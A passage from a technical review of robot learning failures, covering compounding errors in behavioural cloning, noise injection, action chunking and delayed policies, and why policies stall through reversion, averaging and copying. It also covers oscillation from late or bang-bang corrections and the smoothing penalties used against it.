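Action chunks fall under the first of these exceptions, since later actions in a chunk don't depend on the current observation alone. Diffusion policies can fall under the second. Simchowitz and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. If the machine is unstable without control, no choice of policy is enough in general, and the demonstrations have to change.

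### Noise and variety in the demonstrations

Disturbing the demonstrator can supply the recoveries that ALVINN's training data lacked. Laskey and colleagues added small random errors to the operator's commands, so the robot kept straying slightly and the operator kept bringing it back. Their method, DART, tunes these errors to resemble those of the trained policy. With DART and 50 demonstrations, they taught a robot to make a bed. When there were unfamiliar objects on the bed, the robot covered 97% of it with the sheet, compared with 63% after behavioural cloning.

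The tuning may not be necessary. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that a single round of plain random noise can keep errors from growing exponentially, even on machines that are unstable without control. Their proof requires smooth dynamics and an expert that recovers from disturbances. The noise works because it reaches the machine through the commands, as the policy's errors do, so it pushes the machine hardest in the directions where those errors would grow fastest.

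During noisy demonstrations, the robot executes the noisy command, but the recording should contain the clean one. Some demonstrations should have no noise at all. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, training on the noisy commands severely degraded performance at a noise level where training on the clean ones improved it. In such simulations, one round of noise injection roughly matched DAgger without running the learned policy during data collection.

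Adding noise only to the observations takes less work but teaches the policy less. *Accelerating Visual Policy Learning with Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (2026) pairs noisy copies of each state with the original action, and notes that these copies broaden the range of observations without supplying recovery actions. A policy trained on them may continue steadily when it is slightly off course, but it has not learned to return.

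Newer methods are designed to get the corrections without extra work for the demonstrator. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) sets the noise from an estimate of the policy's own error. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) learns how observations and actions vary together in the demonstrations, then generates new observation-action pairs.

More varied demonstrations can have the same effect as noise. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behavioural cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the expert's states are spread widely enough and the expert keeps the machine stable. Simply adding recordings is not enough, as the Mario experiment showed. An operator teaching an arm to pick up a cup could start from many positions and deliberately miss some grasps before succeeding on a second approach.

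### Why action chunks help

Action chunks require no new data. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) sets out the usual argument for them, which is that a policy choosing 20 actions at once makes fewer decisions and so has fewer chances to compound its errors.

Zhang and colleagues give a different explanation, based on stability. Suppose a machine, left alone, shrinks any deviation to 0.8 of its size at each step. Suppose also that the policy has learned the wrong dynamics and responds to a deviation $e$ with a command of $0.4e$, which would be a good correction if the machine reversed the sign of the deviation at each step. On the real machine, the two effects together multiply the deviation by 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 at each step, so after five steps it is about 2.5 times its original size.

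If the policy instead plans all five commands from its first observation, it predicts that its correction will work, so the later commands shrink quickly: $0.4e$, $-0.16e$, $0.064e$ and so on. The real deviation rises to 1.2 times its original size, then the machine's stability brings it down to 0.44 times that size by the end of the chunk. The policy is as wrong as before, but the deviation shrinks because the policy reacts less often to the effects of its error.

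Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. They stress that the robot has to execute the chunk, because predicting it and using only the first action gives no such protection. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved success. The policy received the full state and the demonstrations came from a deterministic, memoryless expert, so hidden information and hesitation by human demonstrators can't explain the gain.

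Lazzati and colleagues, writing in August 2026, found that executing whole chunks is often unnecessary. They compared chunks with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. In another variant, the length of the delay was random at each step. The success rates, in per cent, include these:

| Simulated tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
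|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

A fixed delay accounts for all of the benefit of chunking on LIBERO-90 and about half of it on Tool Hang. A random delay recovers nearly all of the benefit on both. On three tasks with a real robot arm, random delays matched or beat chunking.

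Lazzati and colleagues think a delay helps for two reasons. First, an older observation comes from a time when the robot had drifted less, so it is closer to the training data. Second, the delay helps the policy reproduce pauses. When a demonstrator pauses before pulling a drawer, a memoryless policy receives the same image throughout the pause and can only wait or move at random.

The random delay adds "implicit ensembling". Training on chunks teaches the network to predict the same action from many past observations, and using several of these predictions works like using several models. Ensembles of separately trained networks did better still, raising success on one two-armed task from 12.6% to 41.5%.

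The two explanations are more compatible than they look. In the five-step example, a delay of one step also stops the error from growing, because the policy then uses the second planned command, $-0.16e$, instead of the harmful first one. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, with smooth dynamics, delays and chunks give the same upper bound on compounding error. Their experiments count against Zhang and colleagues' emphasis on executing whole chunks, at least at 15 to 20 commands a second. At 50 to 60 a second, delayed policies performed worse than chunks until Lazzati and colleagues grouped the actions into blocks of five. Zhang and colleagues did not test delayed policies, so ensembling could explain some of the gain in their tool-hanging task.

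Action chunks are safe only on a machine that is stable without constant feedback. Many robot arms qualify because a fast inner controller pulls the arm towards the position the policy commands. HalfCheetah does not, and chunks ruined its performance. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tests for this stability state by state. It disturbs one action, replays the rest unchanged and measures whether the disturbed and original runs converge. Chunks can also cause jerks where one ends and the next begins, which is relevant to oscillation.

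### When the change comes from outside

Executing actions in chunks also delays a robot's response to changes in its surroundings. *Static In, Dynamic Out* (2026) considers policies trained to grasp stationary objects and then used on moving ones. The gripper moves to where the object was when the policy predicted the chunk, and the next observation is even further from the training data.

A fault in the machine can have this effect without any moving object or previous drift. Suppose deviations would grow by 20% per step without control, and the policy's corrections reduce that factor from 1.2 to 0.8. With a fresh error of 0.01 per step, the deviation stays below 0.05. Then a motor weakens and delivers only half of each correction. The factor rises to 1.0, so old errors no longer shrink and the deviation grows by 0.01 per step. After 30 steps it has grown by 0.3, six times the old limit,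 although the policy is as accurate as before.

After such a fault, the observations become unfamiliar only once the machine has responded to the next commands, whereas a change in lighting makes the first image unfamiliar. Errors don't have to accumulate first in either case. Cowling's arms froze more often in dim light, and they stopped at the starting pose, before they could have drifted.

DAgger and noisy demonstrations offer only partial protection here, because they record how an expert recovers on a healthy machine. If a worn motor has left the arm 2 centimetres too low, the noisy demonstrations may include that position, and the policy may command the recovery that would work with a healthy motor. The worn motor will then lift the arm too little again. To learn a stronger command, the policy would need training data from machines with weak motors and a way to detect which kind of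 machine it is controlling.

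## Why a policy stands still in an unfamiliar state

When a machine enters a state that its training data did not cover, training does not determine what the policy does next. Some policies accelerate or swing wildly. Others stand still, which may be because the network's output has drifted towards the average action in its training data, or because the network is averaging two actions that would each have been correct. A policy may also have learned to repeat whatever the machine was doing before, so a stationary machine stays still. How long the standstill lasts depends on how the machine and the policy together respond to small disturbances.

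### Reversion to a constant

Many researchers expect neural networks to behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found something more orderly. As the inputs became less like the training data, the networks' outputs tended to approach a fixed value. This value was often close to the "optimal constant solution", the best single answer for a network that has to ignore its input:

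$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the correct answers in the training data, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the penalty for a wrong answer. With squared error, the constant is the average answer, so for the answers 2, 4 and 9 it is 5. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, the constant is the share of each class. After training on 90 cats and 10 dogs, the classifier would drift towards predicting a 90% chance of cat.

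Each layer of the network multiplies its input by learned weights and adds a bias, a learned constant that does not depend on the input. Training tunes the weights to a fairly small set of patterns. An unfamiliar input only partly matches these patterns, so the multiplication gives a weaker signal, which later layers weaken further. Towards the end of the network, most of the output comes from the biases.

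Kang and colleagues checked these steps on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. When they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the signals in the later layers became weaker, and a smaller share of each signal lay in the directions the weights respond to most. They also calculated what the networks would output if the signal in a late layer were zero, and found that it closely matched the optimal constant.

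A proof for a simplified type of network supports the claim that signals weaken, but the biases give the right constant only if the training examples closest to the decision boundary have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset.

The main experiments used eight training datasets, seven of images of subjects such as animals, household objects, skin lesions and faces, and one of Amazon reviews. The test data differed by using, for example, sketches instead of photographs, patients from other countries, blurred faces and reviews by other customers. The more easily a simple classifier could tell the test data from the training data, the closer the outputs were to the constant. For the reviews, the team kept only those the network had misclassified, which may have exaggerated the effect because networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong.

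Some unfamiliar inputs did not make the outputs revert to a constant. Digits that the team had deliberately altered to fool the network strengthened its internal signals and moved its outputs away from the constant. A network that estimated age from faces reverted when the images were blurred, but gave higher ages when they were speckled with noise, perhaps because the speckles resembled wrinkles. Similarly, a reflection that resembles a cup might make a robot arm reach confidently for a cup that isn't there.

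In all these tasks, the network's answer to one input has no effect on the next input. Kang and colleagues did not test control policies and left imitation learning and RL to future work, so reversion is a plausible but unproven cause of stalling. The PAC policy's idle actions varied very little, as expected under reversion, but a policy that had copied a pause would produce the same pattern.

Reversion may also fail to occur when the input is only a few numbers, such as joint angles or a speed. An image has thousands of pixels and can differ from the training images in countless ways without containing larger values, so it can easily fail to match the patterns the network has learned. A speed outside the training range can only be higher or lower. Suppose a small network has learned, from sideways speeds of up to 2 metres per second, to command a correction of half the speed. Most networks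 use units that pass positive signals on unchanged and block negative ones, and far enough outside the training data, the output of such a network follows a straight line. At 10 metres per second, this one might well command a correction of 5, which is five times the largest correction in training and far from the average. A policy that uses both a camera and a speed sensor could fail in either way, depending on which input has changed.

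### What the average action does to a machine

Reverting to the average output makes a machine cautious only if that output is cautious. Kang and colleagues showed this with networks that could either name the object in a picture or abstain. A correct name earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned nothing. With ten equally common kinds of object, always giving the same name earns $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$ points on average. One network learned to predict the points for each option, so the constant output it reverted to favoured abstaining, and it abstained more often as the pictures became noisier. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data.

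Suppose a drone weighs 9.8 newtons. To climb, its pilot commands 12 newtons of thrust for 2 seconds, then 9.8 for 10 seconds, then 7.6 for 2 seconds to stop. The average thrust equals the drone's weight. Without air resistance, this is true of any flight that starts and ends at rest, because the upward and downward accelerations have to cancel. Over many long flights, the average will be close to the weight even if some recordings begin or end in motion. A policy that has reverted to this average thrust will therefore roughly support the drone, and if a separate inner controller keeps the drone level, the result resembles hovering.

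However, a small error in thrust is enough to end the resemblance. If the thrust is 2% too low, the drone sinks about 2.5 metres in the first five seconds, so a steady hover also needs a controller that holds the altitude.

Other kinds of command lead to other results:

| Policy's output | Average over the training data | Likely result of reversion |
|---|---|---|
| Hand velocity, for an arm that returns to its starting point | About zero | The arm nearly stops |
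| Speed, for a car | A moderate forward speed | The car keeps driving |
| Joint positions | A middling pose | The arm moves to that pose and holds it |
| Motor torques | Torques that may not suit the current pose | The arm sags, or a walking robot falls |

These are only tendencies. If the arm's demonstrations end 300 millimetres from where they began and last 10 seconds, the average velocity is 30 millimetres per second, and the hand drifts instead of stopping. Policies that choose from a fixed list of actions would revert to the frequency of each action in the data. If they then picked the most frequent, many pauses in the demonstrations could make "do not move" the default. The row for cars matters most here, because a car that reverted to the average speed would keep moving.

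### Averaging two correct actions

Squared-error training can produce a useless average even in a familiar state. Suppose that half of the demonstrators in some situation go left, recorded as −1, and half go right, recorded as +1. If the policy outputs the action $a$, its average loss is

$$\tfrac12 (a+1)^2 + \tfrac12 (a-1)^2 = a^2 + 1$$

The loss is lowest at $a = 0$, an action that nobody demonstrated. Going left or right, as the demonstrators did, would double the loss, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not help.

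A policy that averages its demonstrations stands still if the demonstrators moved only sideways, equally to the left and right, but goes straight ahead if they also moved forward. In *Manipulate by Seeing* (Wang, Dasari and colleagues, 2023), a real robot arm had to push a block to a target with an obstacle in the way. Half of the 100 demonstrations passed the obstacle on the left and half on the right. Ordinary behavioural cloning pushed the block straight into the obstacle and failed in all 20 trials. The same method had succeeded in 70% of trials on a pushing task without this choice, also after 100 demonstrations. Two methods that learn to rate possible actions succeeded in 95% and 90% of the obstacle trials.

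Gao and colleagues treat this kind of averaging as a separate problem from distribution shift. The two can combine, because unfamiliar conditions may create ambiguity that was absent in training. In a dim image, for example, a policy may be unable to tell whether a cup is on the left or the right and may aim between the two.

Two recent studies examined how often averaging occurs. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) built four simulated navigation tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 valid routes. A regression policy, which outputs a single best estimate, followed an invalid average route in all four and never succeeded. It also scored 0% with a real surgical robot that could grasp a piece of tissue in two ways. Forgetting an option did far less harm than averaging, as another policy lost one of the two ways during training but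 still succeeded in 85% of the tissue trials.

Demonstrations in standard robot benchmarks rarely show distinct alternative actions for similar observations. Datres and colleagues grouped the demonstrated actions that followed similar observations and counted the distinct alternatives. On five common benchmarks, including LIBERO, they found an average of 1.0 to 1.2 alternatives per situation, and regression policies remained competitive. Policies that average demonstrated alternatives are therefore unlikely to account for many failures on the unaltered benchmarks. The estimate does not cover ambiguities that arise only in unfamiliar states.

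Some policies are meant to avoid averaging by using a hidden code, a set of random numbers that selects one of the alternatives. ACT, the type of network that controlled the connector hand, is one example. During training, a penalty of strength $\beta$ limits how much information the code can carry about the demonstrated action. Datres and colleagues prove that this information, $I$, is at most $C/\beta$, where $C$ is a constant. Distinguishing $K$ equally likely alternatives perfectly takes at least $\log_2 K$ bits, which is one bit for two routes and four bits for 16. If the penalty is too strong for the code to carry this much, the policy produces a single answer. Datres and colleagues consider this likely at ACT's default setting of $\beta = 10$. However, a single answer does not have to be a standstill, and none of Cowling's ACT policies froze.

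### Diffusion policies may drop an alternative

A diffusion policy turns random numbers into actions, so different draws should produce different actions. But this conversion is usually smooth, and a smooth conversion that can produce both "left" and "right" must also produce everything in between.

In a simplified case, a single random number from a standard normal distribution determines the action, which rises from −1 to +1 with slope $L$ as the number passes through zero. The random numbers that give in-between actions span a width of $2/L$, which covers about 38% of draws when the slope is 2 but only about 4% when it is 20. Datres and colleagues found the same pattern in generative policies. On the tasks with 2 and 4 routes, one policy had sharp transitions and succeeded in 100% and 99% of attempts. On the two tasks with 16 routes, its transitions were more gradual, many in-between draws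 gave invalid plans, and it succeeded in 47% and 41% of attempts.

In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed the opposite failure. Their main test starts with a T-shaped block turned 180 degrees from its target, so clockwise and anticlockwise pushes work equally well. They paired every demonstration with its mirror image to make each training batch exactly balanced. Even so, the ten policies they trained used their preferred direction in an average of 97.6% of runs, and eight never used the other direction in 50 runs. The preferred direction varied from policy to policy.

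The cause is averaging inside the network. In training, a diffusion policy receives demonstrated actions with random noise added and learns to recover the originals. Under heavy noise, clockwise and anticlockwise pushes look alike, so the best estimate is their average. As the noise decreases, the network has to separate them. Zhang and colleagues compared the trained networks with an exact calculation from the demonstrations. The calculation produced both directions about equally. At the noise level where the directions begin to separate, the networks' response to the differences between them was only 5.6% as strong as the calculation's. A small accidental bias from training could then decide the direction of almost every run.

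One remedy is to pair each action in a training batch with noise that resembles it, instead of pairing at random. On three simulated tasks, this multiplied the share of the rarer alternative by 6 to 14.6.

A policy with only one route left moves decisively as long as that route is open. If an obstacle blocks it, Zhang and colleagues warn, the policy may fail even though the training data showed a way round. A policy that has to choose between waiting and going could also stall if it drops "go". Suppose it makes a new draw every 0.4 seconds and "go" comes up in 2.4% of draws, the average share of the rarer direction in the block test. The machine would then wait about 17 seconds on average, and if "go" never came up, it would wait forever. This would fit Cowling's Diffusion Policy, which froze after learning from demonstrations that opened with a pause, but the block test did not include a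 choice between waiting and going.

Averaging can also happen after training, when a controller blends several overlapping predictions. In *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, a student describes a simulated household robot that blended its predictions at every step and succeeded in roughly 30% of navigation tasks. When the robot carried out 50 predicted actions before making a new prediction, it succeeded in all of them. The student attributes the improvement to the robot no longer changing its plan halfway, so the blending itself may not have been the main problem.

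### Learning that a stopped machine stays stopped

Suppose a recording shows a car waiting at a red light for 60 steps and then driving for 40. The rule "repeat the last action" predicts 98 of the 99 actions that follow the first one. It fails only when the light turns green, and a car following it would never move off. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, use a similar example to explain the copycat problem. They expect this problem when the expert's actions rarely change and the policy can work out the last action from recent observations. Two identical camera images are enough to show that the car is standing still, even without a speedometer.

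The copycat problem is a form of causal confusion, in which a policy bases its actions on something that merely accompanied the demonstrator's reasons. Human drivers stay stopped because the light is red, and their lack of movement is a side effect. In the recordings, the red light and the lack of movement nearly always occur together. If the policy stops by mistake on an open road, the car is stationary without a red light, a situation that the recordings hardly contain. Causal confusion can also involve other cues. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) describes a robot that relied on its surroundings as well as on the target object, and whose performance dropped drastically after a mild change in the surroundings.

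Wen and colleagues measured copying by training a separate network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. The imitators were more predictable than the experts for all six simulated robots, and for a humanoid the prediction error was almost 40 times smaller. The most predictable imitators tended to perform worst. Some HalfCheetah imitators never started moving.

Hiding past observations from the policy, though the obvious remedy, can make it perform worse, because a single observation may not show how fast the robot is moving. On HalfCheetah, imitators that received only the current joint positions averaged a reward of −38, while those that also received the previous positions averaged 820. The expert collected 1,336.

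Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, tested for copying more directly in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their policy received the current image and six earlier ones. They picked moments when the car was moving and the policy's output was to keep driving, and replaced the earlier images with copies of the current one, which made the car appear stationary. In 40.9% of cases, the policy switched to stopping, although nothing in the scene required it. In test drives, many failures began when the car stopped for an obstacle and never restarted.

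### Attempts to stop the copying

Wen and colleagues added a second network, trained to reconstruct the previous action from the policy's internal signals. The policy learns to remove the information that makes this possible, except what the previous action shares with the next one. On HalfCheetah, the reward rose from 820 to 1,250, close to the expert's. With camera images as input, the improvement was not significant.

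Chuang and colleagues split the policy in two. One part receives the earlier images and learns to predict how the action changes, so repeating the previous action does not solve its task. The other part combines the first part's signals with the current image to choose the action. In the image-copying test, wrong stops fell to 16.2%. In dense traffic in the training town, the number of successful drives rose from 34.1 to 52.0, averaged over three trained policies. DAgger reached 42.7 with 150,000 extra labels from the expert, and a policy without earlier images reached 13.1.

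Another remedy is to hide the revealing input only part of the time. The student's household robot at first jittered in place, because it had learned to continue movements but not to start them. The student reports that hiding the joint positions in up to 60% of training examples solved this. In the CARLA tests, randomly hiding earlier images barely helped in the same dense traffic (35.6 successful drives against 34.1).

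A car can easily be kept moving if collisions are ignored, so stalling and collisions need to be measured together. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) measured both on 100 tasks in the CARLA simulator in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*. They recorded inertia when a car failed a task after standing almost still for at least 15 seconds. Their own system, CIM, predicts the proper speed separately from the route. It predicts the speed from two features of the scene that a statistical test selected from 128 candidates, both related to the positions of other cars. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) used about 9,100 scenarios based on real traffic. Many had a new destination, so continuing the previous motion was often wrong. They then took a planner that had learned by imitation and added reinforcement learning, with rewards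 for progress and penalties for collisions.

| Test | System | Standing or stuck | Collision | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsami and colleagues, training town | Constant speed | 0% | 71% | not reported |
| | Deep Imitative Model | 40% | 25% | not reported |
| | Robust Imitative Planning | 42% | 35% | not reported |
| | CIM | 6% | 14% | not reported |
| Zhou and colleagues | Imitation only | 44.7% | 15.6% | 8.9% |
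| | Imitation and RL | 1.3% | 22.3% | 26.8% |

CIM reduced both kinds of failure, but probably not because it identified the true causes of the demonstrator's speed. A variant that used all 128 features stood still even less often, in 4% of tasks, though it collided slightly more often. Predicting speed separately may have mattered more than selecting causes.

The study also tested the systems in a second town that was absent from the training data. Collisions rose for all three imitation systems, but inertia hardly changed for two of them and fell from 40% to 30% for the Deep Imitative Model. Inertia may therefore depend less on unfamiliar streets than on an unfamiliar combination, such as a stationary car and a clear road, which can occur in any town.

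In tests by Zhou and colleagues, reinforcement learning almost eliminated stuck cars, and the share of completed drives rose from 30.8% to 49.6%. But the combined rate of collisions and road departures doubled, from 24.5% to 49.1%. A run counted as "stuck" if the car did not reach its goal, collide or leave the road, so some stuck cars may have been driving slowly or in the wrong direction.

None of these remedies works reliably across machines and types of input, so inertia and copying remain open problems.

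### When a standstill becomes a trap

A machine that stops for a moment may start again after a gust of wind, a slight tremor or a different random draw. It stays stuck if the policy's action leaves its state unchanged and small disturbances die out. Consider a hand that moves along a line, with position $x$, and a policy that commands a displacement $a(x)$ at each step:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + a(x_t)$$

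The hand rests at any position $x^*$ where $a(x^*) = 0$. If something moves it a small distance $\delta$ away, the distance one step later is approximately

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx \bigl(1 + a'(x^*)\bigr)\,\delta_t$$

where $a'(x^*)$ is the slope of the policy's response. If the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, the disturbance shrinks and the hand returns. This is desirable at the goal. Anywhere else it is a trap, which control theory would call an unwanted stable equilibrium.

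Whether averaging creates a trap depends on the data. Place one cup at −1 and another at +1, and let two people label every position between them with the correct action, which is to cover 20% of the distance to a cup. If one person always chooses the left cup and the other always the right, the average label is

$$a(x) = \tfrac12 \cdot 0.2\,(-1-x) + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.2\,(1-x) = -0.2x$$

The hand rests midway between the cups. If it is pushed 0.1 from the middle, that distance shrinks by a fifth at each step, to 0.08 and then 0.064. If both people always chose the nearer cup, the labels would point away from the middle on both sides. The hand could still rest exactly in the middle, but any small push would send it to a cup.

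Reversion can also trap the arm. Suppose the policy outputs its average joint position, and each step halves the arm's distance from that position. The arm then returns to the average pose after every push, for as long as the input stays unfamiliar. Dim lighting can keep it there, because the image is just as dim in the new pose. If the input was unfamiliar because the arm was in an unusual position, the average pose may well be familiar, and the policy can resume the task from there.

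Reversion to zero velocity is a borderline case, in which a disturbance neither grows nor shrinks. If a gust moves the drone a metre to the side, the policy commands zero velocity there too, so the drone stays in the new place and makes no progress.

Whether a policy that copies the current speed stalls depends on that speed. Suppose a car's policy commands 95% of the current speed plus 0.3 metres per second when the road is clear, and the brakes hold the car whenever the command is below 0.5. At 6 metres per second, the command is $0.95 \times 6 + 0.3 = 6$, so the car cruises steadily. At rest, the command is 0.3, and the car does not move. A nudge to 0.1 metres per second raises the command only to 0.395, so the brakes still hold. A nudge to 0.3 gives a command of 0.585, and the car gradually accelerates to 6. The policy's response to the clear road keeps a moving car going but is too weak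 to start a stationary one. Random variation frees the car only if it occasionally carries the speed past about 0.21 metres per second, where the command reaches 0.5.

Stability can also help a policy recover. *Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery* (Abyaneh, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2024) presents policies whose runs all converge, regardless of the disturbance or the network's trained parameter values. Such a policy can have only one resting state, so the machine cannot get stuck in a second one. In simulated manipulation and navigation tasks, these policies performed substantially better from states outside the demonstrations.

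A policy should bring the system to rest at the goal, but a fault can move the resting point. Suppose a gripper has to descend 10 centimetres to a cup, and a sound policy commands 20% of the remaining distance at each step. A fault pulls the gripper back by 0.2 centimetres per step. When 1 centimetre remains, the policy commands a descent of 0.2 centimetres, which the fault cancels. The gripper hovers a centimetre above the cup and returns to that height after every small push.

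## Why a policy oscillates

A stuck machine stays at rest only while its policy's corrections are mild enough for disturbances to die out. If the corrections are too strong or too late, the machine overshoots, corrects the overshoot and overshoots again. It can also swing back and forth because the policy keeps changing its plan, reaching for the left cup and then for the right one. Overly strong corrections and changes of plan occur even on tasks the policy trained on, and unfamiliar conditions can make them worse. Late corrections cause oscillation mostly when the real delay is longer than it was in training.

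### Corrections that arrive late

Let $x$ be a machine's distance from its target, and let the policy correct a fraction $k$ of it at every step:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k x_t = (1-k)\,x_t$$

The distance shrinks for any $k$ between 0 and 2. At $k = 1$ it disappears in one step, and between 1 and 2 the machine overshoots by less each time. Now let the same correction arrive one step late:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k x_{t-1}$$

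Substituting $x_t = z^t$ gives $z^2 - z + k = 0$. For $k$ above 0.25, the solutions are complex numbers of magnitude $\sqrt{k}$, so the machine swings around the target and the size of the swing changes by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$ per step. The swing dies out only if $k$ is below 1.

At $k = 1$, a machine that starts with two readings of 1 moves through the positions 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and repeats this cycle every six steps. When it reaches the target, the command it receives still corrects for the old distance of 1, so it moves past the target to −1. It never settles, even though the same setting was perfect without a delay. At $k = 1.2$, the swing grows about 15-fold in 30 steps.

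The longer the delay, the smaller $k$ has to be. With a delay of $d$ steps, $k$ has to stay below $2\sin\frac{\pi}{4d+2}$, which is 0.62 for two steps and 0.28 for five. At 50 commands a second, five steps take only a tenth of a second.

Delays of this kind are easy to miss in simulation. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains, many simulators advance only after the policy has returned an action, so computing the action takes no simulated time. A real robot keeps moving during the delays from its sensors, network and communication links. A policy with $k = 1$ could therefore pass every simulated test and still oscillate on the real robot, because the timing is out-of-distribution even though the first observations are familiar from training.

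The textbook recommends measuring the delay on the robot and reproducing it in the simulator. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) measured the communication delay on the four-legged robot Spot and delayed each simulated action by 5 milliseconds. Randomised delays during training can also make a policy more robust, according to *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025).

A policy that has to tolerate a delay usually has to correct more slowly. In the example above, a late correction stops overshooting at $k = 0.25$, but 11% of the original distance remains after five steps. Delay is less of a problem if the policy has learned to choose the present action from an old observation, as the delayed policies of Lazzati and colleagues have.

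Engineers can also change the robot instead of the simulator. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) adds a software layer that makes each real joint respond in the same simple way as the simulated joints did in training. This works only while the motor is fast and strong enough to produce that response.

A simpler remedy is to let the policy act less often. *Tune to Learn* (2026) found that this made rapid oscillation less common when policies moved from simulation to a real robot. The proposed explanation is that the joints have time to settle between commands, so the policy reacts to fewer of the brief, unfamiliar readings that occur during movement. The policy also responds more slowly to real events. The paper also found that the joint-controller settings that made the simulator most accurate could make transfer worse, because the controller then aggressively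 followed the policy's every reaction to noise.

### Why reinforcement learning favours extreme commands

The number $k$ is the steepness of the policy's response near the target. Reinforcement learning often produces a response so steep that the command jumps from one extreme to the other, which engineers call bang-bang control.

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, trace it to the reward. Suppose the action $a$ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1 and its effect on the machine is proportional to its size. Optimal control theory then requires the action at each moment to maximise

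$$m\,a - c(a)$$

where $m$ is the future reward gained per unit of push and $c(a)$ is the cost of the action. If actions cost nothing, the expression is a straight line in $a$, and a straight line has its maximum at one end. The best actions for three values of $m$ are:

| $m$ | No action cost | Cost equal to the size of $a$ | Cost equal to $a^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
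| −0.1 | −1 | 0 | −0.05 |

In the column without a cost, a tiny change in $m$ switches the command from full power in one direction to full power in the other. Near a target, $m$ is close to zero, so noise alone can cause this switch.

Seyde and colleagues checked how much RL policies use the middle of the action range. For several algorithms and a set of simulated robots, they replaced the usual policy, which can output any value in the range, with one that can output only the two extremes. The restricted policy generally did about as well. Many of the ordinary policies had also learned to use mostly extreme actions.

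Mysore and colleagues found the same tendency in a task with no noise and no complicated physics. The agents had to close a gap, and the ideal action was the size of the gap (the case $k = 1$). Instead, they learned a nearly two-valued policy and oscillated around the goal.

A policy that can only move one full unit at a time, always towards the target, can keep overshooting it. If the target is at 0, the policy jumps from 0.3 to −0.7, then back to 0.3, and so on. If its commands arrive one step late, it swings between −1.7 and 1.3, three times as far. A policy with no memory or randomness has to repeat itself once it returns to an earlier state, which may be why some of Amir and colleagues' wheeled robots turned right and left for ever.

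A policy can switch between extreme commands without making the machine swing. A heavy arm has too much inertia to follow a motor command that reverses 50 times a second, so it moves more smoothly than the command. This may be why, in the simulations of Seyde and colleagues, two-valued policies performed about as well as ordinary ones under sensor noise and delays. On real hardware, the switching still wears out parts and wastes power.

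### Penalties for abrupt actions

The obvious remedy is to add a penalty for large or changing actions to the reward. In simulations by Seyde and colleagues, this made actions smaller and smoother. But on a four-legged robot it could also reduce performance on the original reward, and it improved robustness to disturbances only slightly. The side effect was worse when rewards were rare, because the ordinary policies learned to avoid the penalty by idling instead of searching for the reward, and ended up with a return of zero.

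In 2020, Mysore and colleagues moved the penalty from the reward to the training objective of the network. Their method, CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), maximises

$$J - \lambda_T \lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1}) \rVert - \lambda_S \lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(\bar{s}_t) \rVert$$

Here $J$ is the usual RL objective and $\pi(s)$ is the policy's action in state $s$. The first penalty compares the actions in two successive states. The second compares the action in a state with the action in $\bar{s}_t$, a copy of that state with a little random noise added. $\lambda_T$ and $\lambda_S$ set the strength of each penalty.

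The team tested CAPS on a real quadrotor whose policy had to follow a pilot's rotation commands. An earlier learned controller, trained with carefully designed rewards, drew 22.87 amperes on average. CAPS cut this to 4.86 amperes but raised the tracking error from 5.19 to 9.28 degrees per second. A conventional controller without a neural network drew 8.07 amperes and had an error of 5.01 degrees per second. CAPS therefore made the learned controller efficient and safe to fly, but less accurate than the conventional one.

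Smoothing a policy's commands with a filter after training can make control worse. A filter that averages recent commands also delays them, so the machine responds differently than it did during training. When Mysore and colleagues added filters to a well-trained policy in their gap-closing task, some caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and one led to a complete loss of control.

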